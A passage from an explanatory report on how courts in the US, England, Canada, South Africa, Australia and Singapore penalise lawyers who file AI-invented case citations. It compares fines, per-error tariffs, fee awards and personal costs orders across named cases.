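State courts have similar powers. Oregon's Rule of Civil Procedure 17 works much like Rule 11 and also applies on appeal. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), the California Court of Appeal cited the state's appellate rules and a statute on what a lawyer's signature certifies. Illinois Supreme Court Rule 375 covers wilful breaches of the appellate rules and frivolous appeals. Some states cap penalties, including Georgia, where the Court of Appeals can impose no more than $2,500 for a frivolous motion. It imposed the full amount on a lawyer who cited invented cases, according to *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025).

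### Why one power applies and another does not

These differences mean that a judge can penalise a lawyer under one power after finding that another does not apply. In *Seither Cherry Quad v. Oakland Automation USA* (2025), a federal judge in Michigan read a lawyer's explanation for some false citations and concluded that the lawyer had not acted in bad faith, which ruled out a penalty under the court's inherent power. Rule 11 still applied, because it requires lawyers to read the authorities they cite, whatever their intentions.

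The same problem arises with the rules of professional conduct. Daniel Pallen, a Pennsylvania lawyer, was challenging a decision of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and wanted to show that it had treated others more leniently. A non-lawyer gave him summaries of eight earlier DEA decisions, which he put in his brief without checking. Seven of the summaries were inaccurate, and the eighth described a decision that did not exist. The government listed the errors in its reply. By then Pallen suspected that AI had written the summaries, but he still checked nothing and told the court that the errors were "minor discrepancies".

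Chung (2026), writing for the Third Circuit majority in *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, held that Pallen had broken the duty of competence but not the duty of candour. Pennsylvania's candour rule forbids only knowing falsehoods, and it was debatable whether Pallen knew his statements were false, since he had never read the decisions. The duty of competence does not depend on knowledge. Judge Roth dissented in part, reading the candour rule to require that a lawyer who makes a legal argument believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. On that reading, Pallen had broken the rule at least twice.

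The majority's reading fits the word "knowingly" in the rule, but it means a lawyer who refuses to look has a better defence to a charge of dishonesty than one who looks and keeps quiet. Pallen received a reprimand and no fine. The judges said they would probably have fined him if this had not been their first ruling on AI and they had warned him that his competence was in question.

### Four money orders

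The following four cases show how judges turn these powers into a sum.

In *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac LLC*, in the Southern District of Indiana, a lawyer for the defendant, Rafael Ramirez, cited nonexistent cases in three briefs. Magistrate Judge Mark Dinsmore could not find one of the cases, "In re Cook County Treasurer", and asked Ramirez for the correct reference. Ramirez could not find the case either. Dinsmore recommended that a district judge fine Ramirez $15,000, or $5,000 per brief.

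Ramirez admitted that he had broken Rule 11 but argued that a penalty was moot because his reputation had already suffered. In May 2025 the district judge in the Southern District of Indiana rejected that argument because a court always has an interest in lawyers obeying its rules. The judge counted the damage to Ramirez's reputation in his favour, along with his efforts to learn about AI, and noted that he also faced a disciplinary referral. The judge set the fine at $6,000, well below Dinsmore's figure but above the fines of up to $5,000 in earlier cases, which both judges thought had failed to deter.

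*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) was an appeal by a leasing agent who said two property owners had underpaid her. Of the 23 quotations from cases in her opening brief, 21 were invented, although most of the cases were real. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then run it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. He had not read the cases. In September 2025 the California Court of Appeal accepted that he had not known AI could invent legal authority, but held that he should have known. It also rejected his argument that his legal points were sound anyway, because it was his job to find cases that supported them.

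The California judges based the amount on the cost of their own time. In 2013 another panel had found that recent penalties for frivolous appeals ranged from $6,000 to $12,500, mostly reflecting what such an appeal cost the court. The *Noland* judges thought the cost had risen since then, but Mostafavi was remorseful and had not meant to mislead, so they chose what they called a conservative $10,000, payable to the court. The property owners got no fees, partly because they had never told the court what those fees were.

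In *Fletcher*, the false citations appeared in Jaffer's appeal against the fee awards. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at his firm, filed a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, many of them about the law of sanctions. For example, she cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a penalty under § 1927 that the court had upheld. She told the Fifth Circuit that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. Two other sources she named were AI products, which she had not mentioned in her first response.

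In February 2026 Elrod ordered Hersh to pay $2,500 under both Rule 46(c) and the court's inherent power. The Fifth Circuit had said in an earlier case that an admonition may be enough for a first, unintentional offence by a lawyer who has already apologised. Elrod held that those considerations did not help Hersh. Less than a year earlier, a federal magistrate judge in Texas had found that Hersh acted recklessly in another case but had not fined her.

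Three weeks later the Sixth Circuit imposed much larger penalties in *Whiting*. The lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli had filed briefs in three related appeals over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. The judges found more than two dozen false citations and misrepresentations of fact. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never determined whether AI had produced them, because the lawyers refused to say. They called the show-cause order void and accused the court of harassing them.

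Bush ordered the two lawyers under Rule 38 to pay the city's side full fees and double costs for all three appeals. Courts usually award only the fees that the misconduct caused, but he found the problems so widespread that he treated the appeals as entirely frivolous. Rule 38 does not allow fines, so he fined each lawyer $15,000 under the court's inherent power, which required a finding of bad faith. He reasoned that any reasonable lawyer knows a case is meritless if its only support is imaginary, and that the two had tried to force a result that the law did not allow.

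That reasoning is questionable. Bush accepted elsewhere in the opinion that some real case law might have supported the appeals, so imaginary cases were not the only support available. If citing an invented case to win is enough to show an improper motive, then almost every lawyer who files one acts in bad faith, including the Michigan lawyer in *Seither*. The lawyers' refusal to explain themselves, which Bush also relied on, is a stronger basis for the finding.

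Bush said the fines were this large because the misconduct covered three appeals and because the steady stream of new cases showed that smaller fines were not working. He also listed aggravating factors, including that both lawyers had previously been found dishonest towards a court and were appealing against sanctions at the time. Hersh's brief had almost as many errors as theirs, but she paid a sixth as much as each of them.

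The two fines in *Whiting* totaled $30,000. Bush left the amount of the fees and costs open and gave the city's side seven days to file its figures.

### Fines by the citation

Two state appeals courts have tried to make fines more predictable by charging for each error. One is the Oregon Court of Appeals, which in *Ringo*, decided in December 2025, set $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation or false statement of law. The lawyer's brief had two invented cases and one false statement of law, so the fine was $2,000. Judge Lagesen had looked at other courts' penalties and considered these amounts reasonable for a first offence. She also criticized the lawyer's apology for not clearly explaining what had happened.

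In July 2026, the Illinois Appellate Court ordered a lawyer to pay $15,000 for ten errors in two briefs, as *The Rising Cost of AI-Hallucinated Citations* (Oprysko, 2026) describes. He represented Kimberly Scott, a Starbucks employee who was appealing the dismissal of her race discrimination complaint. The briefs contained four invented pieces of statutory language, one nonexistent case, three invented quotations from real cases, and two real cases that did not support the point they were cited for. The lawyer said that he often used ChatGPT and had checked every citation on Lexis, but had missed these errors. He proposed paying $1,000 for the nonexistent case and $500 for each of the other errors, or $5,500 in total. The court instead set a single rate of $1,500 per error.

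Rule 375 applied only to a wilful breach of the appellate rules or a frivolous appeal or argument. The judges found the breach wilful because the lawyer had repeated the invented statutory language in his reply brief. They saw no meaningful difference between kinds of false citation, so they set a flat rate. They set it higher than in earlier cases because they thought courts "have no choice but to increase fines" until those fines deter, according to the ABA Journal's *Appeals court imposes higher sanction on attorney to deter 'unacceptable' misuse*.

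Oregon's fines are $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation, while Illinois's are $1,500 for either error. A brief with six invented cases and four invented quotations attributed to real cases would be fined $7,000 in Oregon (6 × $500 + 4 × $1,000) and $15,000 in Illinois (10 × $1,500). The Illinois fine is three times as large if every error is an invented case, and one and a half times as large if every error is an invented quotation. If the quotations came from the invented cases, a judge would also have to decide whether to impose one fine or two for each case.

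Applying both formulas to real filings shows how far they depart from what other courts have ordered.

| Filing | False citations counted | Actual penalty | Oregon formula | Illinois formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical brief | 6 invented cases, 4 invented quotations | – | $7,000 | $15,000 |
| *Ringo* (Oregon) | 2 invented cases, 1 false statement of law | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,500 |
| *Scott* (Illinois) | 1 invented case, 9 other errors of law or quotation | $15,000 | $9,500 | $15,000 |
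| *Noland* (California), opening brief | 21 invented quotations | $10,000 | $21,000 | $31,500 |
| *Fletcher* (Fifth Circuit) | 16 invented quotations, 4 misstatements of law | $2,500 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

Oregon's higher fine for invented quotations makes some sense, because a search for the case name will expose an invented case but not an invented quotation from a real one. However, neither formula accounts for dishonesty. The two invented cases in Mike Sethi's asylum brief would have cost $1,000 in Oregon, but the Ninth Circuit was much more concerned about the attempt to pass them off as typing errors.

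Oregon's judges have treated their tariff as a starting point. In March 2026 they fined William Ghiorso, a lawyer in Salem whose brief cited 15 invented cases. The tariff for those cases was $7,500, and other errors brought the total to at least $16,500. The judges reduced it to $10,000 because Ghiorso had serious health problems, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. A federal court in Oregon has also borrowed the tariff to fine a lawyer $15,500 in a case it dismissed, NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports.

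Fines set by a tariff also do not compensate the opponent. Lagesen (2026), in *Williams v. Honl*, dealt with a brief in which six of the nine cited cases did not contain the quotations or legal points attributed to them. At $1,000 each, the fine would have been at least $6,000. Instead she ordered the lawyers to pay the other side $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work, most of it spent answering the brief, which the court had since struck out. Lagesen thought it unfair for the other side to pay for answering both that brief and its replacement. She added no fine, because the fee award was already substantial and she did not expect the lawyers to do it again. The Oregon court had not considered fees in its earlier cases, because the opponent either had no lawyer or had not asked for them.

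### Payments to others, training and letters

Some judges have ordered lawyers to pay a third party or imposed a penalty other than money. In *Lifetime Well*, a trademark dispute in Philadelphia, Yen-Yi Anderson of New York and Jeffrey Goldin, the local lawyer, signed a motion with eight false citations. A new law clerk at Anderson's firm had researched it with two AI tools sold by LexisNexis. Anderson said she had told the clerk to double-check every citation and had fired the clerk when the errors came out. She argued that trusting a recent law graduate was reasonable and that she had not even been negligent.

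Kearney disagreed, because Rule 11 makes the person who signs responsible for reading the cases. He also criticised Anderson for firing the clerk instead of training her. In January 2026 he ordered Anderson to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal organisation in New York, a figure reported in Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Kearney did not fine Goldin, who had admitted that he did not read the cases but had since taken a course on AI and arranged to review future filings 48 hours before they were due.

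Kearney ordered both lawyers to send his decision and their firms' new AI policies to legal organisations he named, and to ask those organisations to circulate them to members. Anderson also had to send copies to the judges and lawyers in two other cases where the clerk had used AI. Kearney wanted the order to teach other lawyers, and a letter to a specialist association is more likely to reach them than a payment recorded in a court file. The letters also make each firm's new policy public, so others can see whether it is more than a promise to be careful.

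Rule 11 lists a penalty paid into court as one possible sanction. It does not mention payments to charities, but its list is not exhaustive. A Utah appeals court had already ordered a lawyer to give $1,000 to a legal aid charity called "and Justice for all". In *Scott*, Illinois judges considered ordering the lawyer to take courses and to send their opinion to every judge hearing one of his cases, but decided against it because they were not sure that Rule 375 allowed such terms.

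Other judges have made training and firm procedures the main penalty. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write clear procedures for her firm, but did not fine her (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). The same month a federal judge in San Francisco ordered a lawyer to complete training and circulate the ruling within his firm, and fined him $1,001 (Mealey's, *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations*, 2026). The judge may have added the extra dollar deliberately, since California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the state bar.

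Court-ordered training does not always stop lawyers from citing invented cases. Raja Rajan, a Pennsylvania lawyer, had to pay $2,500 and take a course after he cited invented cases in two motions, but he then did it again in another filing. In April 2026 Judge Kai Scott said she was "appalled", fined him $5,000 and ordered more classes, according to Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations*.

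### Whether the amounts have risen

The largest fines have gone up. Castel imposed $5,000 in *Mata* in 2023. The fine was $6,000 in *HoosierVac* in May 2025 and $10,000 in *Noland* that September. In 2026 it reached $15,000 for each lawyer in *Whiting* and for the lawyer in *Scott*. Fines also rose within Illinois. A year before *Scott*, another panel of the Illinois Appellate Court (2025) fined William Panichi $1,000, or $125 for each of the eight nonexistent cases he cited, and made him give up the $6,925.62 he had earned on the appeal. At the rate per case in *Scott*, the fine alone would have been $12,000.

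The maximum fine can rise without judges in general becoming harsher. Courts now handle far more of these cases than in 2023, and more cases tend to produce a higher maximum even if the typical fine stays the same. Judges also impose the highest fines for the worst conduct, and Irion and Egli had done much more than cite invented cases.

Ordinary fines show no clear increase. In January 2026 Kearney wrote that courts routinely imposed between $1,000 and $10,000, a range that includes the *Mata* penalty. Many fines since then have been near the bottom of that range. In June a federal judge in central Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $1,500, in addition to a suspension, according to Tort Talk's *Artificial Citations Lands Another Attorney in Trouble in Pennsylvania* (2026). Some judges have also reduced proposed fines. Konnath's *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (2026) reports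 that in May a federal judge in Indiana reduced a recommended $7,500 penalty to $2,000, citing recent guidance from the Seventh Circuit.

Fee awards need to be considered separately from fines because they compensate an opponent, so their size depends on how many hours the opponent's lawyers worked and what they charged. The $8,044.25 award in *Williams* averages about $350 an hour, and the same misconduct would have led to a larger award if the opponent's lawyers had charged more. An award also depends on whether the opponent asks for one and proves the amount, which the property owners in *Noland* failed to do.

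Headlines often combine fines with fees or with penalties for other conduct. In December 2025 a judge in Chicago ordered the law firm Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500 and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000 over filings prepared with ChatGPT in a lead paint case. Beecher Local's *Judge: CHA lawyers must pay $59K for citing ChatGPT-created cases* (2025) describes both sums as sanctions. The total can't be fairly compared with the $5,000 in *Mata* unless we know how much of it was compensation. In *LeTennier*, New York's appeals court separated the penalties, charging a lawyer $5,000 for false citations and $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, according to the New York State Bar Association. Only the $5,000 belongs in a comparison of fines for false citations.

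## Orders that lawyers pay costs themselves in Commonwealth courts

Oregon's appeals court made two lawyers pay $8,044.25 for the hours their opponents had spent dealing with a false brief. Judges in England, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore make such orders far more readily because they already rule on costs routinely.

### What the lawyer pays for

Unlike a fine, a personal costs order is based on how much the lawyer's conduct cost someone else, usually the opponent, who receives the money. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University*, the English county court judge Charman (2025) said that a wasted costs order is "compensatory, it is not penal".

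Suppose a solicitor who charges £220 an hour spends two hours looking for five cases that do not exist and another hour writing to the other side about them. The wasted costs are 3 × £220 = £660. If the lawyer who cited the cases withdraws them that day, £660 is about the most a judge can order. If the lawyer calls them slips and refuses to explain, the solicitor may spend six more hours on letters and evidence (£1,320) and pay a barrister £1,500 for a hearing, which brings the total to £3,480. At the Illinois rate of $1,500 per error, the fine for the five invented cases would be $7,500 in both situations.

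The opponent rarely gets back everything it spent. English judges normally assess costs on the "standard basis", allowing only reasonable and proportionate costs and resolving any doubt in favour of the payer. On the more generous "indemnity basis", they ignore proportionality and resolve doubts in favour of the recipient.

Because the amount depends on the other side's costs, a dishonest lawyer whose opponent spots the invented case in ten minutes may owe almost nothing, while a merely careless one who faces an expensive firm may owe thousands. But this method also makes evasive lawyers pay more without anyone having to prove bad faith, because answering each evasive letter adds to the other side's costs.

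### The English test

Section 51(6) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 gives English courts the power to disallow a lawyer's costs or make the lawyer pay someone else's. Under the practice direction on costs, a judge should use it only if three conditions hold:

1. The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently.
2. That conduct caused a party unnecessary costs, or wasted costs the party had already incurred.
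3. It is just in all the circumstances to make the lawyer compensate that party for some or all of them.

The leading case on the first condition is *Ridehalgh v Horsefield*, a 1994 Court of Appeal decision. Improper conduct includes anything that would justify a serious professional penalty. Conduct is unreasonable if it has no reasonable explanation, such as conduct that harasses the other side instead of advancing the case. Conduct is negligent if it falls short of the competence expected of an ordinary member of the profession. A lawyer who files a chatbot's research unread will usually have been at least negligent. An English judge can therefore order the lawyer to pay costs in cases where a federal judge in New York, acting without a motion, could not impose a Rule 11 penalty.

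The procedure protects the lawyer by requiring the judge to give them a reasonable opportunity to make written submissions or attend a hearing, and to either specify the amount or send it to another judge to assess. Courts also reserve the power for clear cases. Charman quoted an earlier ruling, *Fletamentos Maritimos v Effjohn*, which warned against creating a side dispute as expensive and complicated as the original lawsuit.

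Confidentiality is often an obstacle in these disputes. A lawyer's advice belongs to the client, who may not agree to disclose it, and English judges give the lawyer the benefit of the doubt on anything confidentiality prevents the lawyer from explaining. This problem mostly does not arise with invented authorities. In *Ndaryiyumvire* the solicitor said that his client had not waived her privilege, and Charman could not see how anything that passed between them could justify citing a fictitious case. It also takes little evidence to show that a case does not exist. For both reasons, false citations suit a summary procedure better than most allegations of bad lawyering.

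### Ayinde at first instance

The English case that Dame Victoria Sharp's court examined in June 2025 had begun two months earlier as an argument about costs. Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man with kidney disease, was challenging Haringey council's refusal to house him. His barrister, Sarah Forey, drafted grounds that cited five nonexistent cases. The grounds also said that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 required the council to house him while it reviewed its decision, but the subsection only allows the council to do so.

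On 4 February 2025, the council's lawyers asked for copies of the five cases. Ayinde's solicitors, Haringey Law Centre, replied a month later that they could easily explain any citation errors but did not have to. They called the errors "cosmetic". The council then applied for a wasted costs order against both the law centre and Forey.

Ritchie (2025) heard the application in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* on 3 April. The council had ignored an order to file a defence and had disregarded medical evidence that Ayinde's life was at risk. Because it had broken the court's orders, Ritchie barred it from taking part in the main hearing. He still let it argue about wasted costs, because he regarded the lawyers' behaviour as separate from the housing claim.

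Forey told Ritchie that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list summarising them, and that she had dragged *El Gendi* from the list into her draft. Ritchie rejected this because she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist. The council's barrister suggested that she had used AI. Ritchie made no finding on that because Forey had not given sworn evidence, and the test did not require him to decide it. He held that it was improper to put fake cases in a court document and unreasonable to dismiss them as minor once the council had pointed them out. He said it would also have been negligent to take them from an AI tool without checking. He found that she had included the cases deliberately, "not caring whether they existed or not".

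Ritchie found that the correspondence that began in February had caused the loss. The council's bill covered work from 4 February, the day it first asked for the cases. If the lawyers had answered frankly that week, the council would have had very little to claim. On the third condition, he decided that the council's own defaults did not outweigh what the lawyers had done.

The council claimed £5,147, partly for its failed request to be let back into the main case. Ritchie allowed its barrister's fee of £2,100 plus tax and its court fees in full but reduced the solicitors' charges, which brought the total to £4,000. Forey and the law centre had to pay £2,000 each.

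Earlier in the day, the judge had ordered the council to pay £13,500 towards the costs of Ayinde's claim, which had succeeded in getting Ayinde housed. After the wasted costs ruling, he reduced that amount by £7,000.

| Item | Before the wasted costs ruling | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Forey's fee for documents | £1,500 | £500 |
| Forey's fee for the hearing | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| Law centre's fees | £10,000 | £5,000 |
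| Council pays Ayinde's side | £13,500 | £6,500 |
| Ayinde's lawyers pay the council | – | £4,000 |

The council paid a net £2,500 instead of £13,500. Unless the lawyers could recover the difference from their client, who had been homeless, the false citations cost them £11,000, of which only £4,000 was compensation for the council's wasted work. Cutting the drafting fee makes sense, because the five invented cases made the pleading less valuable. The £5,000 taken from the law centre is harder to justify as compensation. Ritchie did not connect it to any hours of work, and said only that the solicitors' involvement "should be marked". It was in effect a fine, and it benefited a council that had itself defied the court.

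### When an English firm pays for its staff

Sharp's court endorsed Ritchie's approach in June 2025 but qualified it, saying that putting false material before a court for the court to treat as genuine is improper, unreasonable and negligent "subject to any explanation". Charman had to decide how far an explanation could excuse such conduct.

In July 2025 the solicitors' firm Gordon & Thompson applied to amend Gloriose Ndaryiyumvire's claim against Birmingham City University, citing two cases that did not exist. The next day the university's solicitors asked for copies. The firm did not answer, but filed a new application without the cases and told the court that it had filed the first one by mistake, according to Hands in *Alexander Bradford secures wasted costs order against solicitor’s firm*, a note from the chambers of the university's barrister.

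The solicitor in charge, Raphael Newton, later explained that an administrative employee had drafted the application with the research feature of LEAP, a case management program that many English firms use. The employee mistook the draft for a finished document, signed it above Newton's printed name and filed it while Newton was unwell. Newton had attended training on LEAP and said nobody had warned him it could invent cases.

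Charman accepted this account and accepted that using LEAP was probably reasonable, but he did not excuse the firm, because solicitors are responsible for what their staff do and no one had checked the cases. He ordered the firm to pay the university's wasted costs, on the indemnity basis according to Hands, although he said the figures he had heard so far sounded high.

The judge made no order against Newton personally, reasoning that administrative staff had put the false material before the court and that the real failure was one of management. Earlier in the same judgment, he had said there could be no doubt that Newton put forward fictitious authorities. The two statements are difficult to reconcile, but the result is sensible, because ordering one solicitor to pay costs would not fix the problem at a firm that lets an untrained employee sign and file court documents.

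The firm withdrew the false application after four days, and no judge relied on it. A written explanation followed, then a hearing on 2 October, which Charman adjourned because Newton said he had not received the papers. After a second written explanation, there was another hearing on 14 October with a barrister on each side. Much of this was needed to treat the lawyer fairly, but in a case with two invented authorities, the inquiry can easily cost more than the costs wasted by the false application.

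An English court may instead order nothing. *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (Grimshaw, 2026), decided in April 2026, concerned three documents that solicitors had filed in a small claims appeal about the return of goods. One still contained the comment "your client was a litigant in person", apparently a note from the software to the solicitor. The cited cases all seemed to exist, but some had the wrong reference and others had no bearing on the appeal. A paralegal had used research tools that included LEAP's, and the supervising solicitor had not verified the results.

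Grimshaw called the failure inexcusable and referred two solicitors to their regulator, but made no wasted costs order. None of the opponents attended the hearing to ask for one. A judge can raise wasted costs without being asked, but the lawyer must have wasted a party's money, and Grimshaw found no significant effect on the case apart from the extra court time. The opponents' barrister had written about the citations in his argument for the appeal, which presumably cost his clients something, but nobody estimated the amount. Costs orders work poorly in small disputes, where neither side can afford to spend much on exposing the errors.

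### South Africa

South African lawyers call a personal costs order *de bonis propriis*, Latin for "from one's own goods". Judges reserve it for conduct that departs so seriously from professional standards that it would be wrong to make the client pay. An ordinary mistake is not enough. The opponent will usually get its costs either way, so the judge is deciding whether the lawyer or the client should pay them.

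In *Parker v Forsyth* (2023), South Africa's first well-known case, a Johannesburg magistrate declined to order the lawyers to pay costs themselves. They had sent their opponents a list of non-existent authorities generated by ChatGPT. The magistrate considered them careless and overzealous rather than dishonest, and treated ordinary costs and the embarrassment as sufficient.

By January 2025, a High Court judge in KwaZulu-Natal was less forgiving in *Mavundla v MEC*, a dispute between a politician and the provincial government. The firm Surendra Singh and Associates had cited nine cases, only two of which existed. A trainee (articled clerk) had done the research. Judge Bezuidenhout called the case back twice, on 22 and 25 September 2024, to find out where the citations had come from.

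Singh, the head of the firm, argued he should not have to pay for those appearances. According to GroundUp's *Lawyers in deep trouble for using AI to draft court papers*, he said his firm was small and complained that the court had put his clerk under "uncalled for duress" by making her appear. He also suggested the government's advocate was equally to blame for not checking the citations. Bezuidenhout thought Singh was refusing to take responsibility for what his staff had done.

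The judge ordered the firm to pay for the two appearances because it would be unfair to charge the client for them. She directed that it pay "only on scale A", according to the judgment quoted in EBnet's *Litigants take heed*. Scale A is the lowest of the three rates at which South African courts let a winner recover an advocate's fees. Michalsons, a South African law firm, reads the order as a signal of the court's disapproval, but the low rate suggests a milder view. The client had to pay for the rest of the case himself, which he had lost for other reasons.

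*Parker* and *Mavundla* differed in their facts as well as in the judges' patience. In *Parker* the false list went to the other side's lawyers, who found the problem, whereas the firm in *Mavundla* relied on its false cases in open court and the judge had to investigate. *Mavundla* also involved two identifiable days of work that would not have happened otherwise. A judge who wants to spare the client needs identifiable work like this, so that its costs can be separated from the general bill.

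### Canada

Canadian courts can make two kinds of costs order against a lawyer. One, which British Columbia calls "special costs", is meant to punish and covers close to the winner's full legal bill. The other, an ordinary costs order, only compensates for the costs the lawyer wasted. In *Zhang v Chen* (2024), the court declined to order special costs against a lawyer but still made the lawyer pay ordinary costs.

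Wei Chen, who lived in Shanghai, wanted his children to visit him in China. His Vancouver lawyer, Chong Ke, filed an application in the British Columbia Supreme Court that relied on two cases. The lawyers for the children's mother, Zhang, could not find the cases and asked for copies. ChatGPT had invented both, according to Fasken's *Cautionary tales of using AI chatbots* (2024). Ke apologised, and the application went ahead without the two cases.

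Zhang's lawyers asked for special costs against Ke, but Justice David Masuhara refused. Law360 Canada's *Generative AI still no substitute for professional expertise B.C. judge says* (2024) reports that he called such an award against a lawyer an "extraordinary step" that requires reprehensible conduct or an abuse of process, and held that negligence does not meet that standard. He took the test from an earlier appeal decision, *Nuttall v. Krekovic*, which refers to deliberate dishonesty or malice. Ke's conduct troubled him, but he did not think she had meant to deceive anyone.

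LexBlog lists two facts that counted in Ke's favour: she had withdrawn the cases before the hearing, and Zhang had a well-resourced legal team. The withdrawal is a good reason for leniency, but Zhang's resources are not, or at least they reflect no credit on Ke, who did not choose her opponent. A parent without a lawyer might never have discovered that the cases were false.

Masuhara then ordered Ke to compensate the other side personally for the time it had wasted on the invented cases, as Canadian Lawyer's *BC lawyer ordered to pay up for attempting to use ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’* (2024) reports. Chen had to pay the rest of the costs of the application. British Columbia's family court rules allow an order against a lawyer who has wasted costs through neglect or some other fault, so his finding that Ke was honest did not help her. It is quite normal for a court to make a compensatory order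 without finding any intent to deceive, although the headline of Global News' *Court hits B.C. lawyer with costs over fake AI-generated cases* (2024) mentioned the lack of intent as though it made the order surprising.

The smallest order came from Canada's Federal Court in *Hussein v Canada* (2025), an immigration case. A lawyer had relied on an AI research tool without telling the court and cited cases that did not exist. In a follow-up decision, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally. Parties to immigration cases in that court normally bear their own costs whoever wins, so there are few costs that a lawyer could be ordered to pay.

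*Reddy v Saroya* is at the other extreme. In 2025 the Alberta Court of Appeal found invented authorities in a written argument that an outside contractor had drafted and a lawyer had filed. In 2026 the court ordered costs of $17,550. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a Toronto lawyer who keeps a database of these cases, told Law Times that no Canadian court had imposed a larger penalty over such citations by June 2026 (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

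A tribunal ordered the $31,150 in that headline, and it is not a personal costs order in the usual sense. Shahryar Mazaheri, a suspended Ontario lawyer, represented himself in two motions against the Law Society of Ontario. He used AI to write his arguments and sworn statements, and cited both nonexistent cases and irrelevant real ones. Because he was also the losing party, the tribunal did not need a special power to make him pay. It made him bear "the full costs of his actions" in both motions, not just the cost of the hours the law society had spent looking for cases, and treated his careless use of AI as an aggravating factor. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a lawyer acting for a client would owe.

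Zheng counted seven Canadian decisions about invented citations in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026. In 81% of these decisions, people without lawyers were responsible for the citations. Law Times reports that the courts sanctioned lawyers in the other 32.

### Australia and Singapore

Judges of Australia's Federal Circuit and Family Court can, under its rules, order costs against a lawyer who has wasted them through negligence, improper conduct or some other default. The court hears most challenges to visa decisions, and several of its false citation cases are visa cases. In *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration* (2025), a lawyer had used Anthropic's Claude to find authorities and Microsoft's Copilot to check them, and four of the cases did not exist. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay the government's costs of $8,371.30 personally. Checking citations with a second chatbot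 does not replace looking them up in a database, and the lawyer in *Noland* also submitted false citations after using four chatbots.

A year later the same court ordered the migration solicitor Gurdial Singh Ranji Singh to pay $9,600. *$9k penalty for lawyer’s ‘unacceptable’ use of AI* (Neilson, 2026) reports that he cited six invented authorities in his client's case and then five more in the proceedings about costs, and admitted it only when the court asked. The sum was partly for the false citations and partly because he had twice failed to attend hearings about costs, whether in person, by video or through a representative.

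In *Murray v Victoria* (2025), a claim by Aboriginal people to rights over their traditional land, the Federal Court instead ordered a firm to pay the costs that the other parties had wasted, on the indemnity basis. A junior solicitor had prepared the references in a court document without proper access to the sources. As in *Ndaryiyumvire*, the firm had not checked one person's faulty work.

Singapore's courts follow the English three-part test. In *Tajudin v Suriaya* (2025), the court ordered a lawyer who had relied on one invented case in written submissions to pay the opponent S$800 personally. The award was small because the opponent's lawyers had spent little on finding out that the case was false.

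Even so, these inquiries can be long. In 2026 Justice S Mohan of the Singapore High Court had to decide the consequences of two fictitious authorities in the closing submissions of a family dispute over an estate, which the plaintiffs' lawyers had discovered. He had to assess the conduct of both the defendants' lawyer and another solicitor whom that lawyer had engaged to help. His costs judgment runs to 40 pages, according to Legal Wires, a website that summarises court decisions. An inquiry of that length is close to the expensive side dispute that English judges have warned against.

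### How the countries compare

| Country | Fault the court must find | What the lawyers had to pay | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct | £4,000 in *Ayinde*, plus £7,000 in lost fees; indemnity costs in *Ndaryiyumvire* | Barrister and law centre equally in *Ayinde*; the firm in *Ndaryiyumvire* |
| South Africa | A serious departure from professional standards | Costs of two appearances in *Mavundla*, at the lowest scale | The firm |
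| Canada | Neglect or other fault for ordinary costs; reprehensible conduct or abuse of process for special costs in British Columbia | Costs of the wasted time in *Zhang*; C$100 in *Hussein* | The individual lawyer |
| Australia | Negligence, improper conduct or other default | A$8,371.30 in *JNE24*; A$9,600 from Singh; indemnity costs in *Murray* | The individual in the first two; the firm in *Murray* |
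| Singapore | As in England | S$800 in *Tajudin* | The individual lawyer |

The fault standards differ less than their wording suggests. A lawyer who files AI research without reading it is negligent by any measure, and negligence is enough for a personal costs order in England, Australia, Singapore and most of Canada. South African judges require more serious fault, but Judge Bezuidenhout found that standard met when seven of nine cited cases did not exist, without finding that the lawyers had lied. American rulings discuss bad faith at length, but in these countries it matters mainly when an opponent asks for punitive costs.

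The amounts are too few and too varied to give a typical figure. Kearney gave the usual range for American fines as $1,000 to $10,000. Converted to US dollars, all the fixed sums in the table are below the top of that range, and two are below the bottom. The difference between S$800 and A$9,600 reflects how much work the opponent had to do more than how badly the lawyer behaved.

Whether the firm or the individual pays depends largely on who made the mistake. Judges have ordered the firm to pay where a trainee, a junior or an administrator did the research and no one senior checked it. They have ordered an individual lawyer to pay where that lawyer both used the tool and presented the result. The distinction matters little to a sole practitioner, but in a larger firm an order against the firm reaches the people who decide on training and supervision.

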